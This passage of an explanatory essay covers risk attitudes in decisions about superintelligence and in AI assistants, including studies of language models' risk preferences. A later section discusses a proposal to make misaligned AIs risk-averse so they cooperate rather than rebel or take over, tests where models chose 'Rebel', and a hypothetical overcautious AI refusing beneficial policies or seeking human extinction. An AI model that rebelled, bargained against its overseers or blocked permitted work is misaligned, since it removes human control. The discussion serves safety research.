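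We can add Hugo's kind of caution by squaring the probability of survival. The acceptable risk for 10% growth then falls from 35% to about 19% when γ is 1.01, and from 4.9% to about 2.5% when γ is 2. So his risk function roughly halves the acceptable risk, whereas raising γ from 1.01 to 2 divides it by about seven. In Jones's model, disagreement about the acceptable risk is therefore mostly about how much people gain from becoming far richer.

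Extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, which is why a lower death rate makes a planner with a high γ accept so much more risk. In another of Jones's examples, AI doubles how long people live while the number born each year stays the same. A utilitarian who gives later years full weight would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange.

### Longer lives for people alive today

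In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who already exist and treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence. Russell and others have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

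(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation is risk-neutral about years of life. If 40 and 1,400 years are treated as fixed lengths of life, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 83% for Emil, who values a life at the square root of its length in years, and for Grace, who instead squares the probability of surviving. A ceiling on the value of a life can lower the limit much further. Someone who thinks no life, however long, could be worth more than twice a 40-year one would accept at most a 50% risk.

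Bostrom also models people for whom each additional year of good life adds less utility, and finds that high risks are often still worth taking. Such a person is cautious like Dora if later years really are worth less to them, and like Emil if they just don't want to gamble with those years.

Most of the paper is about when to build superintelligence. Waiting could make it safer, but people would go on dying of other causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's models, the best choice is usually either no delay or a delay of less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves slowly but still enough to justify waiting. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, it is best never to build superintelligence.

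These limits count extinction only as the early death of everyone now alive. They give no weight to the loss of all later generations, which Bostrom leaves to future work. Ada and Hugo rank whole futures, including any later generations, so the 97% figure does not apply to their question.

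## The risk attitudes of AI assistants

Any assistant that acts under uncertainty has some attitude to risk, whether its developers chose it or it emerged from training. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) show why this matters with an example of two people planning dinner. Nate and Kate both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a dull restaurant, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant anyway, while Kate reserves a table at the dull one. An assistant that maximized expected value would send both of them to the fashionable restaurant, which isn't what Kate wants.

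### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of assistant. A *proxy* represents its user, as a press representative does, and copies the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a product for getting good results. Its developers set its attitude to risk, or let users choose from a short list.

One reason to build proxies is that other people will treat a proxy's emails and appointments as its user's own, so a proxy much bolder than its user misrepresents them. Proxies also suit people who dislike risk in itself. Users may also distrust an assistant that takes much bigger risks than they would, or be frustrated by one that is much more timid than they are.

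The tool is modeled on pension plans. The brokerage Charles Schwab shows savers how three portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014. In the conservative portfolio, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000, with a worst loss of 14% along the way. In the aggressive one, it would have grown to about $892,000, with a worst loss of 44%. Savers choose for themselves, but the experts who drew up the list left out extreme options, such as an all-stock portfolio.

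Limits like these protect users and other people. A self-driving car shouldn't copy a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Even a cautious attitude can have reckless results. For example, a car serving someone who dreads being late might speed to arrive on time. Users' attitudes can also work against their own aims. Someone who plays safe with each investment separately will probably retire with less. Developers have their own reasons to set limits, because they share responsibility for what their systems do.

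Developers can also combine the two approaches, for example by copying the user's attitude within limits or offering a default that users can partly adjust. Whatever they choose, Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against leaving users with responsibility they can't exercise. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and only the test driver was charged, although the car had sounded an alert just 0.2 seconds before impact. An assistant that asks for approval at the last moment puts its user in a similar position.

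On balance they favour tools. Their case is strong for pensions, because savers can look at 45 years of returns and see what each attitude would have cost them. No such record could exist for choices about humanity's survival. Developers who set an assistant's attitude to extinction risk would have to rely on their own judgement of how cautious to be, and it isn't clear why that judgement should replace Ada's or Hugo's.

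### Learning a user's attitude

A proxy can get evidence about its user's risk attitude by looking at what the user has done, asking the user to describe their own attitude, or offering imaginary gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues judge these sources by their validity (whether they measure the right thing) and their reliability (whether they give consistent results). They don't rank all three, but they rate imaginary gambles lowest, because these are less valid than real behaviour and less reliable than people's general descriptions of themselves.

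An investment assistant with access to someone's trading history can see real decisions of the kind it will have to make. But the history may not show which alternatives the person considered, so the assistant might conclude that they rejected a stock they had never looked at.

The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that asking people how willing they were, in general, to take risks gave a fairly reliable measure of their risk attitudes. The answers also predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. But people's willingness to take risks in one area, such as driving, health or finance, was only moderately correlated with their willingness in others, and a single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation.

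The best-known set of gambles comes from the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. They offered people ten choices between a safe gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safe gamble four times and then switches. Between 56% and 81% of people, depending on the version, chose the safe gamble more than four times.

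When Holt and Laury raised the prizes in their gambles, people became more cautious if the money was real but not if it was imaginary. So people seem to underestimate how cautious they would be when a lot is really at stake. In a later review, Holt and Laury found that which people rank as more cautious also depends on which set of gambles is used.

This makes it hard for an assistant to learn how Ada feels about the risk of extinction. She has never chosen between futures for humanity, so there are no past choices to use as evidence, which would be the most valid kind. The standard gamble is an imaginary lottery with the highest possible stakes, where her answers are least likely to match what she would really do. A general description of her attitude to risk would be more reliable, but it might mostly reflect how she feels about financial and driving risks.

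Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an assistant start by asking the user to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The assistant then puts the user in one of five broad classes. Someone who answers 0 or 1, for example, would get to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 would get there one hour before. The assistant adjusts this setting based on the user's choices, but it doesn't apply what it learns about flights to investments.

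Dillenberger and Lu's newer test for separate domains could give an assistant a better way to judge when someone's attitude to one kind of risk applies to another. But the test relies on precise answers about gambles, and people's answers are so noisy that an assistant would have to ask the same questions many times.

### Comparisons without any risk

Developers who train an assistant on comparisons between guaranteed outcomes can't learn how a person feels about gambles, however many comparisons they collect. Dora, Emil and Grace all put M at 60 on a scale from X at 0 to F at 100, so they would answer every such comparison in the same way, but only Dora accepts the bold plan, which has a 70% chance of F.

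This mistake is easy to miss because the usual training method turns comparisons into scores that look like utilities. It assumes that the chance of someone picking A over B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Suppose someone answers many comparisons and picks M over X 95% of the time and F over M 73% of the time. The method puts M about 2.9 points above X and F about 1 point above M, so on a scale where X is 0 and F is 1, M scores about 0.75. An assistant that averaged these scores would prefer M to the bold plan, which averages 0.7. Now suppose the person thinks harder about F and M and picks F 90% of the time. M's score falls to about 0.57, and the assistant switches to the bold plan. The scores changed because the person's answers became more consistent, and the person was never asked about risk.

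We can learn something about gambles from comparisons when the results are uncertain. Someone who marks one investment recommendation as better than another is in effect choosing between gambles. But the assistant would have to know what odds they had in mind to learn their attitude to risk from this choice.

### Counting caution twice

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and count the same caution twice. Suppose it asks Grace what chance of F she finds as good as M for certain. Because she squares probabilities, she answers 77.5%, and the assistant records a utility of 0.775 for M. It then learns from a questionnaire that Grace is cautious, so it squares probabilities as well, even though the 0.775 already includes her caution.

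| How the assistant scores M | How it treats the chance of F | Chance of F it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's value, 0.6 | leaves it unchanged | 60% |
| Grace's value, 0.6 | squares it | 77.5% |
| Utility from her gamble, 0.775 | leaves it unchanged | 77.5% |
| Utility from her gamble, 0.775 | squares it | 88% |

Grace wants a plan that offers an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of X, since she scores it at 64 and M at 60. An assistant that counts her caution twice scores the plan at 0.64 and M at 0.775, so it turns the plan down. It would also turn the plan down for Emil, whose caution is already in his utilities.

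Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend recording how much someone wants each outcome separately from how they feel about risk. They compare Kate with Tate, who doesn't mind risk but dislikes the food at the fashionable restaurant. Kate and Tate might make the same reservation for different reasons, and a single number for each restaurant would hide this. But keeping the two records separate prevents double counting only if the numbers for outcomes aren't derived from preferences between gambles.

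Their own 0-to-10 question could easily lead to double counting. Someone might answer 2 because extra money does little for them, because they dislike gambling with what they value, or because they give bad outcomes extra weight. If the assistant already knows how little the person gets from extra money, it shouldn't treat the whole answer as further caution. Double counting can also happen when one team estimates utilities from users' gambles and another adds a cautious default without knowing whether those estimates already include the users' caution about risk.

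### How language models treat risk

An assistant built on a language model also starts with whatever attitude to risk the model acquired in training. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from several families on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Among both larger and smaller models, those that write out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that answer straight away.

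They then studied one reasoning model in detail, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. It chose between sure amounts and gambles with stated odds, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. Its choices switched sharply when the gamble's average payment passed the sure amount. The researchers found almost no distortion of probabilities, and each extra dollar counted about as much as the last.

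Without other instructions, the model ranks gambles by their average winnings. That rule satisfies independence, but it doesn't make the model a good proxy for people. Most of Holt and Laury's subjects were more cautious, even when only a few dollars were at stake.

The neutrality was also fragile. When the prompt told the model to feel mildly afraid, it never gambled, and when told to feel angry, it accepted gambles that paid less on average than the sure amount. Tak and colleagues also added emotional patterns directly to the model's internal activity, with smaller and less reliable effects. If an assistant reacts to its user's mood in a similar way, a frightened user and a calm one might get different advice about the same plan.

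The model strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance, although the researchers had tried to word the choice neutrally. This matters for choices between whole futures because nobody knows the odds of extinction. A model that looks risk-neutral in a test with stated odds may behave quite differently when advising on a real policy.

Training for good behaviour seems to make models more cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) compared a base model with a version trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. The trained version made more cautious investment decisions in both a simple question and a more realistic scenario, and the difference was largest for periods of recession. The researchers also told models with different amounts of this training to be risk-loving or risk-averse, then asked each model investment questions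 100 times. The models responded differently to the same instructions. A user who tells an assistant to "be careful" may therefore get more or less caution after the developer updates the model.

Later tests have compared more models and more kinds of decision. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares six models with 100 people on navigation, medical triage and investment. It separates each model's or person's assessment of how risky a situation is from the decision that follows. Most of the models were consistent within a task, and those that were more risk-tolerant in one task tended to be more risk-tolerant in the others. The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's. A developer who wanted to offer users a range of risk attitudes therefore couldn't rely on a selection of existing models, because many users would find none that suited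 them.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between portfolios never systematically violated stochastic dominance. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom which requires that adding a third option doesn't change how two others compare. This is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, so violating it isn't the Allais pattern. Such a violation may be just as awkward for an assistant, because its choice between the cautious plan and the bold plan could depend on whether someone had added a third plan that nobody wanted.

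The same tests found that when two portfolios are identical, models often favour the one in a particular position on the page. This bias is harmless in itself, but it shows why researchers need to vary how they ask. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) uses surveys, lotteries and dilemmas to study 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It puts most questions to each model ten times and swaps the order of the two lotteries in half of the trials. Anyone measuring an assistant's risk attitude before release would need similar precautions.

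### AIs that are cautious about their own resources

A recent safety proposal would train AI systems to be risk-averse about what they themselves get. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider an AI that is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose it wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It has little to lose by rebelling, because people will shut it down or retrain it if it starts making paperclips openly. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying it to cooperate, so that it has something to lose.

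An AI could want an enormous share of resources in return for cooperating. If it values every unit of resources equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will want more than half the universe. If it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, it will want about 98%.

Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs so that resources, such as money and computing power, have diminishing marginal utility for them. In their main example, an AI with resources worth w dollars has a utility of

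u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This function rises quickly, then flattens out towards 1, so a 50% chance of taking over the universe is never worth more than 0.5. A 51% chance of receiving x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about 394. As a wage, this comes to about ten cents a day. Even if the curve flattened out 10,000 times more slowly, a payment of about $3.94 million would be enough, and a very capable AI could easily earn that much for its developers.

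An AI like this satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory. It might resemble Dora, who gets less from each additional unit of resources, or Emil, who dislikes gambling with what he values. The difference doesn't matter for this purpose, because only the AI's choices between gambles are relevant.

Thornley and MacAskill consider REU but prefer this curve. If an AI followed REU and its utility had no ceiling, a large enough prize could always tempt it to rebel. An AI that violated independence would also be open to money pumps, and might reason itself into being less cautious. An AI with this curve that refuses a bet will also refuse any series of independent bets like it, unlike Samuelson's colleague, who refused one bet but wanted a hundred of them. It also doesn't become bolder as it gets richer.

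An AI's own attitude to risk doesn't determine how it should treat risks to its user. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take bigger risks with the fund's. Developers could pay a risk-averse AI in a similar way, so that it took as much risk on a user's behalf as that user wanted.

### Objections to the proposal

The most serious limit is that payment works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in rebelling. If it is 90% sure that it could take over and 80% sure that people would pay, no sum is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and expect to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could admit to being misaligned or do safety research before stronger ones arrive.

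Making an AI too cautious is also dangerous. With a more sharply curved utility function, it might steal $10 when 99% sure of getting away with it rather than work for a 51% chance of $394. Paying AIs also gives them resources they might misuse, though Thornley and MacAskill reply that ten cents a day adds little to the power of a system that is already running companies. They admit that an AI that didn't care about resources at all might be safer. But almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so such an AI may be very hard to train.

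Extreme caution about losses causes a different problem. An AI with the example curve would give up any gain, however large, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. If the AI wanted only human welfare and treated welfare as it treats resources, a tiny chance of a hellish future might lead it to refuse to help with a policy that would almost certainly do great good. It might even try to cause human extinction to rule out something worse, for much the same reason that Hugo preferred extinction to a gamble between flourishing and tyranny.

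Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment would often keep such an AI obedient, because it could spend the money on softening a catastrophe. But if an instruction made catastrophe a thousand times more likely, the AI would follow it only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it could receive and spend the money if the catastrophe happened. They therefore advise companies not to combine this curve with the goal of maximising welfare. They think it fits much better with an AI whose main goal is to follow instructions within limits.

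### From a hundred dollars to the universe

Developers can't offer an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so they have to use small gambles and hope that what it learns will carry over to larger ones. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic, partly because risk aversion seems easy to teach. In one earlier experiment, 32 training examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

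In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how far such caution carries over. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave them written choices in which the largest prizes were up to 98 orders of magnitude bigger. "Cooperate" offered a better chance of a modest payment, and "Rebel" offered a smaller chance of a vast one. Before training, the model Qwen3-8B chose "Cooperate" about 2% of the time.

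| Training method | Choices to cooperate at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Examples of cautious answers | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a pattern to the model's internal activity | 39% |

The effect also appeared in larger and smaller versions of the model and in models from Google and Meta, which is striking given that the training used such small sums. But even after the best training, Qwen3-8B chose to rebel in about three cases out of ten, and Zhang and colleagues say this isn't consistent enough for a safeguard. The models were also only answering written questions, and a misaligned AI with a real opportunity to escape human control would have reasons to act differently.

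They also found that the training partly carried over to gambles over lives saved and over money for a user. This suggests that caution may also spread to decisions where developers don't want it. Thornley and MacAskill want an AI to be cautious about its own wealth, but an assistant that became equally cautious about its user's savings would represent Nate poorly. For Kate, whose caution the assistant already takes into account, the added caution would be another form of double counting.

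### Advising on a risky policy

Suppose a minister, Hugo, is deciding whether to adopt a policy that would speed up economic growth, perhaps by loosening the rules on a dangerous technology. Without the policy, there is a 1% chance of extinction (X), and otherwise humanity reaches M. With it, the chance of extinction is 3%, and otherwise humanity reaches G, a richer version of M. Hugo gives X, M and G values of 0, 1 and 1.05. These figures are invented, and his values aren't derived from his preferences between gambles.

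He could ask three assistants for advice. An expected-value maximiser averages his values, weighted by probability. A proxy squares the chance of survival, as he does. A tool with a cautious default uses the most risk-avoidant attitude that Buchak considers reasonable, raising the chance of survival to the power of about 2.6.

| Assistant | Without the policy | With the policy | Advice | Highest total risk it accepts |
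|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | 0.990 | 1.019 | adopt | 5.7% |
| Proxy for Hugo | 0.980 | 0.988 | adopt | 3.4% |
| Cautious tool | 0.974 | 0.970 | reject | 2.9% |

The proxy and the expected-value maximiser agree here, but they would disagree if the policy raised the total risk to 4%. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction precisely enough to distinguish 2.9% from 3%, so the last column would be more useful to Hugo than a yes or no.

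A badly designed proxy would reject a policy that Hugo wants, because it would count his caution twice. If it inferred the value of G from his gambles, it would put G only about 2.5% above M, since his caution would already have reduced the gap. If it then squared the chance of survival as well, it would score the policy at 0.964, against 0.980 without the policy. It would accept a total risk of at most 2.2%, less than the cautious tool accepts.

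The advice Hugo gets depends more on how much better he thinks the richer world is than on which assistant he uses. All three would advise against the policy if he thought G was only 2% better than M, and all three would recommend it if he thought G was 10% better. Similarly, the acceptable risk in Jones's model of AI and growth depended mostly on how much people gain from becoming richer. So an assistant should spend at least as much effort finding out what Hugo thinks of G as measuring his attitude to risk.

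The cautious tool's advice also depends on how it describes the outcomes. M and G each cover many possible futures, some much better than others. If the values of these futures follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 0.2 that Thoma and Weisberg used, the tool now recommends the policy, which scores about 0.833 against 0.829 for the alternative. The uncertainty makes survival worth less to a cautious rule, while the gain from growth is still 0.05. The expected-value maximiser's scores don't change.

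A proxy for Hugo applies one minister's risk attitude to everyone the policy affects, including people who would refuse the extra risk. A cautious tool might protect those people, but it could also prevent a richer world that most of those affected would have chosen. If many governments used the same tool, its developers' choice of default could determine how much risk is taken on behalf of much of the world. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but they may have much less control over the companies behind a few widely used AI systems.
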